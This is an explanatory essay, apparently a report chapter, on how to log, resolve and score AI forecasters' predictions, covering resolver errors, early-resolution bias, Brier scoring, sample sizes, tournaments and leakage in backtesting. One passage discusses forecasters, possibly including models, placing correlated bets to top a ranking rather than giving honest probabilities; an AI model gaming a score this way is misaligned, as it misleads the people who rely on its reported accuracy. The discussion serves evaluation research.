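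Each revision needs its own entry. If a model gives the bill 70% in January and 10% on the day before the deadline, overwriting the first number leaves only the 10%, which will look impressive if the bill fails. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns to each question three times and submits its last forecast, from one day before resolution, for scoring. This fairly tests forecasting one day ahead, but someone who wants to know in January whether a bill will pass in March needs a score for the January forecasts.

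Here is a complete entry for the housing bill, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 0412, first forecast on this question |
| Question | Will both chambers of the state legislature pass the Housing Supply Bill between 10 January and 31 March 2026? |
| Criteria | Yes if both chambers pass the same text by the deadline; the governor's signature is not required. Otherwise no. Void if the legislature publishes no bill history by 30 April |
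| Source | The legislature's online bill history |
| Probability of yes | 70% |
| Time of forecast | 10 January 2026, 15:42 UTC |
| Deadline | 31 March 2026, 23:59 UTC |
| Model | Example Model 3, version of 2 December 2025, one answer at the default randomness |
| Prompt | Full text, saved with the entry |
| Tools and harness | News search, at most ten articles; harness version 2.3 |
| Evidence | Saved copies of six articles, including one on the crowded calendar and one on the committee chair's support |
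| Model's reasoning | Full text, saved with the entry |
| Reason for logging | Standing rule: log every forecast with clear criteria and a deadline within a year |
| Outcome | No |
| Resolution | 2 April 2026, by a staff member who had not seen the forecast; copy of the bill history attached |

The last two rows stay blank until April. The others must not change after 10 January, so they need some protection against tampering. If the model lowers its forecast to 45% on 20 February, the software adds an entry with the new probability, time and evidence, and a reference to number 0412.

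ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting models, logs forecasts on a fixed timetable (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). The organisers publish 500 questions at midnight UTC, and teams have until the end of that day to submit forecasts. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later and start resolving them after 14 days.

### Which forecasts to log

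Open Philanthropy's staff choose what to predict, and Prieto warns that they may unintentionally pick easier events. Their long-range forecasts were about as accurate as their short-range ones, possibly because they attempted long-range forecasts only when the outcome looked fairly predictable.

The problem is even worse if the outcome affects what goes into the log. Suppose an overconfident model makes 100 forecasts at 70% and only 60 of the events happen. The log depends on users to report results, and they report 90% of the successes but only half of the failures. The log then holds 54 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 73%, which makes the model look slightly underconfident.

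Logging every forecast would prevent this, but many forecasts can't be resolved, and resolving the rest takes work. Bosse and colleagues' system drafted 14,073 questions and kept only 1,499 after removing duplicates and filtering for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Questions people type into a chat window are unlikely to be more precise. Popular subjects would also dominate the log, since a thousand users asking about the same election would create a thousand entries about one event.

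A sensible compromise is for the software to log either every forecast that passes a fixed test or a random sample, and to decide whether to log each forecast when the model makes it. The software should also count the forecasts it leaves out, so that readers know what share of the model's forecasts the record covers.

ForecastBench gives every forecaster the same questions, which prevents cherry-picking. But its results measure a model's performance on those questions, which may differ from its performance on the questions its users ask.

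### Forecasts buried in conversation

A chat assistant often makes predictions without stating them as forecasts. For example, it might tell a user that a housing bill "will probably get through" without giving a probability or a date.

According to an internal Open Philanthropy document that Prieto quotes, "seems likely" could mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance. If a program converts every "probably" in old conversations to 70%, that number is the program's guess at what the model meant. Counting how often the model was right when it said "probably" would still be useful, but it couldn't show whether the model was overconfident.

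A missing deadline is worse. As Prieto notes, nobody can ever mark a prediction without one false, because the event may still happen. Human forecasts have long had this problem too. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasts made ten years or more ahead and found many too imprecise to judge.

In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) used a language model to find apparent foresight in ten-year-old comments from a forum popular with programmers. One comment in the resulting *Hall of Fame* earned an A+ for being "very accurate about the need for real generics", a feature of programming languages. The comment may well show good judgment, but the grade involves no probability or deadline, and the model had access to the outcome when it interpreted what the comment had predicted. Grades like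 this can help identify people worth listening to, but they can't measure calibration.

Getting the probability during the conversation works better. When the model writes that the bill will probably pass, the software can prompt it, in the same context, for a precise event, a deadline and a probability. Bosse and colleagues' system does something similar when it writes questions. One agent proposes a rough question and another adds definitions and criteria. The second agent may change a numerical threshold, so the model should give its probability only after the wording is final. Even then, the log would measure the accuracy of the model's stated probability, say 70%, while the user saw only "probably" and may have taken it to mean 90%.

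### Deciding what happened

At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually also scores it, because they are the one in touch with the grantee. Prieto acknowledges that this could lead people to settle unclear cases in their own favour, perhaps subconsciously.

Prediction markets need a set procedure for deciding outcomes, because money depends on the answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes two. At Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, staff check the outcome against a source named in advance and send unclear cases to a committee. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period, between two hours and two days. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputes. Only about 1.5% of proposed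 answers are disputed, so these slow and expensive votes are rare.

Even a carefully logged forecast can't be resolved reliably if the question is badly worded. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes a market that depended on a ranking of AI models, because the rules didn't specify which ranking to use. Published rankings can disagree on the same day, so the result would have depended on which one the operator chose.

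According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, forecasting platforms mostly deal with unclear questions by voiding them or giving an arbiter the final say. Ambiguity is also more likely over longer periods. For example, if a question relies on a particular newspaper's reporting and the newspaper closes, the question can't be resolved unless its criteria name a second source.

Even a clear question can go unanswered. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a forecast in which the charity evaluator gave a 60% chance that its best estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then, GiveWell had not updated the estimate because it lacked new data. It plans to check the forecast once it has, but the new estimate will use later data, so strictly speaking GiveWell will be answering a different question.

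Void entries should stay in the log with the reason for voiding them. Otherwise a forecaster could improve their record by finding reasons to void the questions they forecast badly. For the same reason, whoever decides to void a question should not know the forecast.

### Language models as resolvers

An expert resolved 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions by hand, with some help from AI, taking an average of 13 minutes on each. At that rate, all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Bosse and colleagues used three Gemini 3 Pro agents to resolve the questions and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent to settle disagreements. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions.

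The automated system made four errors on the 100 questions the expert checked. It gave one false yes and one false no, and it failed to void two questions. From these results, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) had already reported an error rate below 5% for a simpler resolver with web access.

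The Gemini agents alone would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions. The expert voided three of the 100 because the required data did not exist; in one case, a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need voiding, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus.

Agents also struggle to establish that something did not happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would know. But one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents got this wrong, because a lack of search results doesn't show that nothing happened. Answering correctly required searching a database, which most agents do badly.

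Kota found much higher error rates on 1,189 Kalshi questions. Three older or smaller models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, each agreed with Kalshi's official result 81% to 82% of the time. All three worked from the same set of up to ten sources from a single search, whereas Bosse and colleagues' agents could run their own searches. Bosse and colleagues also discarded every question that looked hard to resolve automatically, so their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate on questions users ask.

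Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. Kota's best method was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a similar pattern from Chainlink Labs, where the older GPT-4o resolved 1,660 Polymarket questions. It was right on 99.7% of the sports questions but did much worse on less straightforward ones. Answers that people proposed to UMA were 98.2% accurate overall.

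Adding more models helped Kota very little. A vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases DeepSeek got wrong. Letting the models read each other's arguments and change their answers cut accuracy to 76%, because models that had been right switched to the wrong answers of confident models.

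More usefully, Kota found that agreement between models can show which questions to give to people. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. People have to resolve the rest. The models disagreed on 24% of political questions but only 13% of sports questions, so a record containing only the automatic answers would over-represent sports.

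The most contentious questions may have no independent answer to check a forecast against. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compared five models with UMA's final decisions on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. It found that models could approximate those decisions, though some were less reliable than others. Such agreement shows that a model can predict how UMA's voters will decide, but the voters may be wrong.

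### How resolver errors distort the record

An error rate of 4% may seem small enough to ignore, but it matters for confident forecasts. Let q be the share of events that really happen and e the chance that the resolver records the wrong answer, whichever way the event went. The share that appear to happen is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With q = 0.95 and e = 0.04, this is 0.912 + 0.002 = 0.914. A perfectly calibrated model's 95% forecasts will appear correct only 91.4% of the time, so the model will look overconfident.

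The errors pull every frequency towards 50%, and the distortion is worst at the extremes. Events that happen half the time are unaffected, and those that happen 70% of the time appear to happen 68.4% of the time, which is only a small change. But when a calibrated model assigns events a 99% probability, about one in a hundred fails to happen, and the record will show almost five in a hundred failing.

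If the error rate is known, simple algebra recovers the true frequency:

q = (observed frequency − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, (0.914 − 0.04) / 0.92 gives back 0.95, but e is hard to know. If every error were a reversed answer, the error rates in Bosse and colleagues' interval could make events that happen 95% of the time appear to happen anywhere from 86.2% to 93.6% of the time. Checking 100 answers by hand is therefore not enough to tell whether a model's 95% forecasts are slightly overconfident.

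Resolver errors may also run mainly in one direction. Suppose a resolver misses one event in ten because the news barely covered it, but never reports an event that did not happen. Events that actually happen 95% of the time will then appear to happen 85.5% of the time, and those that happen 20% of the time will appear to happen 18%. The model's probabilities will look too high across the whole range.

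A model that resolves its own forecasts may also repeat the mistakes it made when forecasting. If it misreads an article about the bill in March and misreads the next one in the same way in April, the error will make the forecast look right. Having a different model resolve the forecasts helps only partly, as the overlap between DeepSeek's and Llama's mistakes suggests, so people still need to check a random sample of the answers.

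### Why early results mislead

Even if every forecast is resolved correctly, scoring the record too soon can make it misleading. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening by the end of December, and 40 of them eventually happen. By June, 20 have happened, and the other 80 can't be resolved as "no" until the end of December. A score based only on the forecasts resolved by June would therefore show a 40% forecast coming true every time.

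In June, every resolved entry is therefore a "yes". If the log is scored then, events given a 40% chance will appear to have happened 100% of the time, and the Brier score will be 0.36. By the end of December the log will hold 40 yeses and 60 noes, so the frequency will match the forecasts and the Brier score will be 0.24. Someone who adjusted the model's probabilities in June to fit these early results would have pushed good forecasts far too high.

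*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect with a simulated forecaster that assigns each of 100,000 events its exact probability. Its forecasts look too low at every date until the last deadline has passed. The bias also appears in real data from Metaculus, where 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future. These questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency of "yes" by 1.47 percentage points at a given forecast probability.

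The remedy is to group forecasts by deadline and score each group, or cohort, only after its deadline has passed. In June, this means leaving out 20 outcomes that are already known. A "no" can also come early, for example when a team is knocked out of a competition it was predicted to win, and it too should be scored only after the deadline.

Researchers who test models on past questions need the same rule. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test made up of resolved questions, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which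 every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Nearly all the forecasts in a cohort must also be resolved before anyone scores the cohort. At Open Philanthropy, staff had not yet resolved 36% of the forecasts that had come due, often because they leave this until a grant comes up for renewal. Prieto warns against treating the unresolved forecasts as a random sample.

Waiting for deadlines is slow when they are years away. Lehmann's preferred solution is to ask for probabilities spread over time. If the model had also given each event a 20% chance of happening by the end of June, those forecasts would form their own cohort in July, with 20 yeses and 80 noes.

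## Scoring the record, and how many forecasts it takes

A few lines of code can score a cohort once its last deadline has passed and its entries have outcomes. Interpreting the score takes more care, because a poor forecaster can score well on easy questions, and over a few dozen forecasts luck can affect the score more than skill does.

### Choosing the score

People will use the record to choose between models, prompts and tools, so the score must favour honest probabilities. Some studies of AI forecasters report accuracy, which does not favour them because it counts a forecast as right whenever it falls on the correct side of 50%. Suppose 60 of 100 bills pass, and one model gives every bill a 60% chance of passing while another gives every bill 100%. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.40. The Brier score is proper and penalizes the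 second model's false certainty. Paleka and colleagues recommend accuracy only as a rough check.

A proper score can stop being proper after a change that looks harmless. ForecastBench ranks forecasters by the Brier Index, which is

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the index, perfect foresight earns 100%, and always forecasting 50% earns 50%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because squared errors are hard to read, and they described it as proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the error.

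For the 100 bills, converting each model's average Brier score to the index gives 51% to the model that said 60% and 37% to the model that said 100%. Converting every forecast separately and then averaging gives them 52% and 60%, which reverses their ranking. This happens because the square root of a single squared error is the absolute error, and scoring by absolute error rewards exaggeration. ForecastBench averages first, so it ranks models in the same order as the Brier score does.

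The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As FutureSearch points out, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a 3% forecast from a 0.3% forecast, although the odds differ tenfold. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.94 and 0.99, while the logarithmic scores are −3.5 and −5.8. A forecaster who said 0% would get minus infinity, so one wrongly recorded outcome can ruin a good record. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration.

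### What the Brier score is made of

A single Brier score can't show whether a forecaster needs better calibration or better information. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To compute them, put forecasts with the same stated probability into a group. Group k has nₖ forecasts at probability fₖ, and a share oₖ of its events happened. Across all N forecasts, the share that happened is ō, the base rate. Then

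calibration error = Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² / N

discrimination = Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² / N

base-rate uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here are ten invented forecasts. The last three columns are totals for each group, before the division by N.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened | Share | Brier penalties | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
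| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 50% | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21, a calibration error of 0.01 and discrimination of 0.05. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.21.

Forecasting the base rate of 50% for all ten events would have scored 0.25. This forecaster improved on that by 0.05 by sorting likely events from unlikely ones, then lost 0.01 by giving the groups the wrong probabilities. Changing every 90% to 75% and every 20% to 25% would have lowered the score to 0.20. No other probabilities for these groups would have scored better, so any further improvement would have required sorting the events more accurately. The split is exact only when all the forecasts in a group are identical, so putting 76% and 84% in one group leaves a small remainder.

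Judging forecasters by calibration alone can favour the less useful one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five favourites won, which is 20% rather than the forecast 10%. But their Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099), because the gain in discrimination outweighs the calibration error.

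### A baseline on the same questions

Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it can be much larger than the other two parts. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A model with a Brier score of 0.05 may therefore have no forecasting skill, while one with 0.20 may have a good deal.

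Mixing the two kinds of question doesn't solve this. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions, and scores 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, and scores about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better average, which doesn't show the first's remarkable skill at predicting rare events.

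Comparing each score with a baseline on the same questions avoids most of these mistakes. For bills like the housing bill, the baseline could be the share of similar bills that passed in earlier years, or the prediction market price if there is one. The price of a contract that pays one dollar if a bill passes is roughly the market's probability that it will pass.

For example, in July 2024 ForecastBench collected forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) finds that their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved. Market prices scored 0.100 on the same questions, so the superforecasters did better than the market. They would look slightly worse if their score were compared with the market's 0.077 over 3,175 questions from many rounds.

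Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Many of the entrants had received a market price from ten days earlier as part of the question. ForecastBench's own test models typically had a Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions without that price and 68.1 with it. They would have got about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their own judgment made the forecasts worse.

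Scores can change even when the forecasts do not. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, and the average difficulty changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier. Their advantage over the market, measured as a difference in Brier scores, stayed the same.

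Developers comparing two versions of a system should likewise subtract one version's score from the other's on each question and study the differences. FutureSearch found that its production system beat the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010, with a 95% interval of about ±0.003, over 1,810 shared questions. The interval is this narrow because a hard question worsens both systems' scores, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Halving the interval would still take four times as many questions.

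### How many forecasts it takes

The ten forecasts in the table provide almost no evidence about calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made four forecasts at 90%, two at 50% and four at 20% would, on average, have a calibration error of 0.05 by chance. The forecaster in the table had an error of only 0.01 by luck.

For n independent forecasts at probability p, the standard error is the typical distance between the observed share and p when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Its formula is

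√(p(1 − p) / n)

After 30 forecasts at 80%, the standard error of the hit rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or about 7 percentage points. A calibrated model should get about 24 of the 30 right, but anything from 20 to 28 would be unsurprising. A model whose 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time would also land in that range nearly three times out of four, so 30 forecasts can reveal severe miscalibration but not ordinary overconfidence.

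To work out how many forecasts would be enough, let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true frequency. The approximate number is

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks for errors in both directions. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fault if it exists. For 80% forecasts that come true 70% of the time, the sum in the numerator is 0.784 + 0.386 = 1.170. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 137 forecasts. If the true frequency is 75%, the error is half as large and the test needs 528 forecasts. Detecting that 95% forecasts come true only 90% of the time takes about 185.

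These are the numbers of forecasts needed at one probability level. If only a tenth of a log's forecasts are near 80%, the log needs about 1,370 resolved forecasts to include 137 of them. A person making one forecast a day would take almost four years. Testing each level separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten levels and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, a perfectly calibrated model has a 40% chance of failing at least one test. Combining levels or subjects reduces the number of forecasts needed, but requires assuming that they share the same kind of error.

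Small samples also inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). Chance makes the observed frequency too high in some groups and too low in others. ECE counts the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so the gaps add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts, 20 at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The true calibration error is zero, but the measured ECE will average about 0.07. With 1,000 forecasts divided evenly among the same five levels, it will average about 0.023, and with 10,000 about 0.007.

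The trained models described earlier had ECEs of 0.104 on 293 questions and 0.043 on 965. If forecasts were spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of roughly 0.06 on the first test and 0.03 on the second. The second model's ECE may therefore have been close to the best result its test could show.

An ECE should be compared with the values that perfect calibration would produce on the same set of forecasts. A program can estimate these by drawing random outcomes as if each of the model's stated probabilities were correct, computing the ECE, and repeating this a thousand times. If the model's actual ECE is well within the resulting range, the record provides no evidence of miscalibration. The model could still be miscalibrated, because a small sample may not reveal even a large error.

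### Questions that share a cause

A popular assistant could collect 1,370 forecasts in a morning, but many would concern the same few events, and the formulas above assume independent outcomes. If a log holds 137 forecasts about bills in one legislature, and an unexpected election result stops most of those bills, their failures have a single cause.

A standard approximation treats n forecasts as worth only

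n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, where m is the number of forecasts in each related batch and r is the correlation between outcomes within a batch. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 137 forecasts are worth about 49. A thousand copies of one question, with a correlation of 1, are worth exactly one.

When many questions depend on the same cause, a forecaster can also get a good score by gambling. Suppose a test contains 100 questions about the year after an election between two candidates who are equally likely to win. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler assumes that the first candidate will win and gives every event 90%. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise.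 The average of the two, 0.41, is much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but the gambler finishes far ahead half the time.

Paleka and colleagues warn that when many models are compared, the top-ranked one may have got there through a bet of this kind. They quote the winner of a forecasting contest about 2022, who admitted structuring answers to maximize the chance of coming first. It is unclear whether current models make such bets consistently enough to benefit. The remedy is to test over several separate periods, moving both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, because otherwise the same election could decide every test.

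### Bias and run-to-run variation

A language model may give the housing bill 55% in one run and 85% in the next, with the same prompt and the same evidence. This variation costs points even if the answers are right on average. If an event has a true chance q and the model's answers average p̄, the expected Brier penalty is

(p̄ − q)² + variance of the answers + q(1 − q)

The first term is the squared bias. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing and four runs give it 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. The average is 70%, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is 0.0125, and the unavoidable part is 0.24. Submitting the average of the four answers would remove the variance but leave the squared bias.

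Run-to-run variation can look like bias in a record. Suppose each event in a long series has a 70% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 50%, 70% or 90% at random. The events it gives 90% will happen only about 70% of the time, and so will the events it gives 50%. The record will show overconfidence at 90% and forecasts that are far too low at 50%, even though the model's average forecast is correct.

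Anyone can measure the variation between runs today by asking the same question twenty times. Measuring bias requires outcomes, and twenty answers about one bill can be checked against only one outcome. If the log includes every run, its owner can calculate how much of the calibration error averaging would remove. Averaging can't remove overconfidence that all the runs share, as the medians in *Future-as-Label* showed.

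### Tournaments as outside scorers

Developers don't have to build all of this themselves. In a public tournament, the operator writes or selects the questions, records the time of each forecast, judges the outcomes and computes the scores. Two tournaments matter most for AI forecasters.

Metaculus runs the first, FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. A bot is a program that calls one or more language models, usually with tools for searching the news. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later, so people had little chance to step in. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records on Metaculus answered 99 of the same questions in a private project, where the bots could not copy them.

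Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of ten bots. It picks the ten that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, which stops a bot from joining the team through luck on the shared ones. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

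If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". When the bots give the event an 80% chance and the professionals give it 70%, the bots gain 13 points if it happens and lose 41 if it doesn't.

The most recent result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), where the professionals beat the bots by an average of 0.26 points a question (two-sided p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up in about 93% of seasons.

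The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the season's results were compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 6 points for the bots. With results this scattered, one season can reliably reveal only gaps of about nine points or more. Confirming a true gap of 0.26 points would take over a thousand times as many questions.

One season's results can therefore rule out a gap as large as the bots' deficit of 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, but they can't show which team is better now or that the bots improved over the summer. The bots' score rose from −1.25 in the spring to −0.26, but the p-value for the change was 0.784. The longer series is more informative. The professionals won by a statistically significant margin in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025 and in neither of the two since.

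One season is even less useful for judging whether a particular bot is calibrated. Roughly 166 of the spring questions, about 56%, had yes-or-no answers. If a bot's forecasts on those questions were spread evenly over ten levels of probability, only about 17 would be near 80%, and the share of them that came true would have a standard error of about 10 points.

The second tournament, ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is larger and is designed to include only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are submitted. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from public data, such as stock prices and counts of riots. New entrants must wait 50 days to join the main ranking because earlier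 results are too unstable.

Different forecasters answer different questions, so ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. The adjustment allows comparisons between systems released years apart, but these can be very indirect. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so comparing them depended on chains of other models.

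### Where AI forecasters stand

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The highest-ranked, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test for a difference, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. The institute cautioned that extrapolating from its human forecasts, which dated from 2024, was becoming less reliable, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

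Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. *Not So Fast* also asks whether the top systems are forecasting independently or mostly repeating market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus's figures suggest that copying can't fully explain the leaders' position, since Cassi's system scored well above what copying would have earned.

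Other results support the same conclusion. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people that was still under way. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but compares such results to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

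The best systems are therefore about as good as the best human forecasters on well-defined questions that resolve within months. This may not hold for other kinds of question. Alexander reports that experts still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how a crime rate would change if a city cut its police budget. He adds that both human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating progress in AI, an error that a good average score across all subjects can hide.

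### Who holds the records, and what they do with them

Tournaments give AI forecasters something close to a checked record, but the operators and developers hold it. The language model inside a bot has no access to the bot's scores unless the developer puts them into its context or uses them in training. FutureEval's rules also allow a developer to replace the model halfway through a season, and the bot's record then combines the results of two models.

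Developers disclose only part of what they do with these records. Metaculus's *FutureEval* notes that most winners combine several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration and limit how extreme it can be. Adjusting for calibration normally requires past forecasts with outcomes, so many winning developers probably use some kind of record. Bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey disagreed about whether such adjustments help. None of the 33 features that Metaculus tested had a statistically significant relation to performance after it corrected for the number of tests.

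Descriptions of individual systems are less helpful. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, lists its search tools and models and says it checks forecasts against the platform's rules and combines several runs, but describes no step that uses the bot's past scores. In Cassi's published method, one model reviews the reasoning of several others before producing the final forecast, and there is no mention of earlier results. The company Torchcast, which had the top three places in ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, discloses only that its private system combines its own trained models with commercial ones. Any of these developers may be using their records without telling competitors.

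Some developers point to trading profits instead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander writes that a founder told him an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch argues that profits are weak evidence of calibration because they also depend on the size and timing of bets, fees, and what other traders know.

FutureSearch keeps the design of its best system private, but it is unusually open about how it uses outcomes. It tests every change on a large set of resolved questions and uses live tournaments as the final check. A live tournament would take months to show whether a new prompt helped, and by then the questions and the news would have changed.

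### Forecasting the past

Pastcasting, or backtesting, tests a forecaster on resolved questions using only the information available before the outcome. The training studies described earlier relied on it. Its main advantage for building a record is speed, since someone who needs 137 resolved forecasts at 80% can collect them in an afternoon.

FutureSearch's current set, BTF-3, has 1,907 questions, of which 1,515 have yes-or-no answers. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages that FutureSearch saved before the question resolved. The agent starts at a simulated date and searches these pages, and the server returns only those published by that date. A full run takes a few hours and costs around $2,000, at about $1 per forecast with a leading model. FutureSearch reports that systems rank in much the same order on these questions as on live ones.

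However, a second run adds no new outcomes. If a developer tries fifty prompts on the same 1,907 questions and keeps the best, part of that prompt's advantage will be a lucky fit to those questions. Only live questions protect completely against this. The developer can get partial protection by setting some questions aside for the final test.

The more serious danger is leakage, where information from after the simulated date reaches the forecaster. Leakage can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model's 80% forecasts would come true 70% of the time without leakage, but in a set of 100 such forecasts it half-remembers 25 events that happened. All 25 will come true, along with about 52 or 53 of the other 75. That makes 77 or 78 successes out of 100, so the model will appear to need almost no correction.

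The weights are one source. The cutoff date that developers publish is only a guide to how recent a model's information is. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It answered that it had no information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it produced the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that the date might have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

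Telling the model to ignore what it learned later is unreliable because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably date their own knowledge. The paper's method instead breaks a model's reasoning into claims, traces each to a date, and lets only verified claims contribute to the forecast.

Search engines also leak later information, even when the user sets a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to the months before the announcement. One page, supposedly dated 14 January, highlighted the prize. The ranking of results can also reveal later events, even if every page is dated correctly. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely discussed only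 after the pandemic began. Saving old pages, as FutureSearch does, solves the dating problem but not necessarily the ranking problem, since a modern search program may still select pages using later information.

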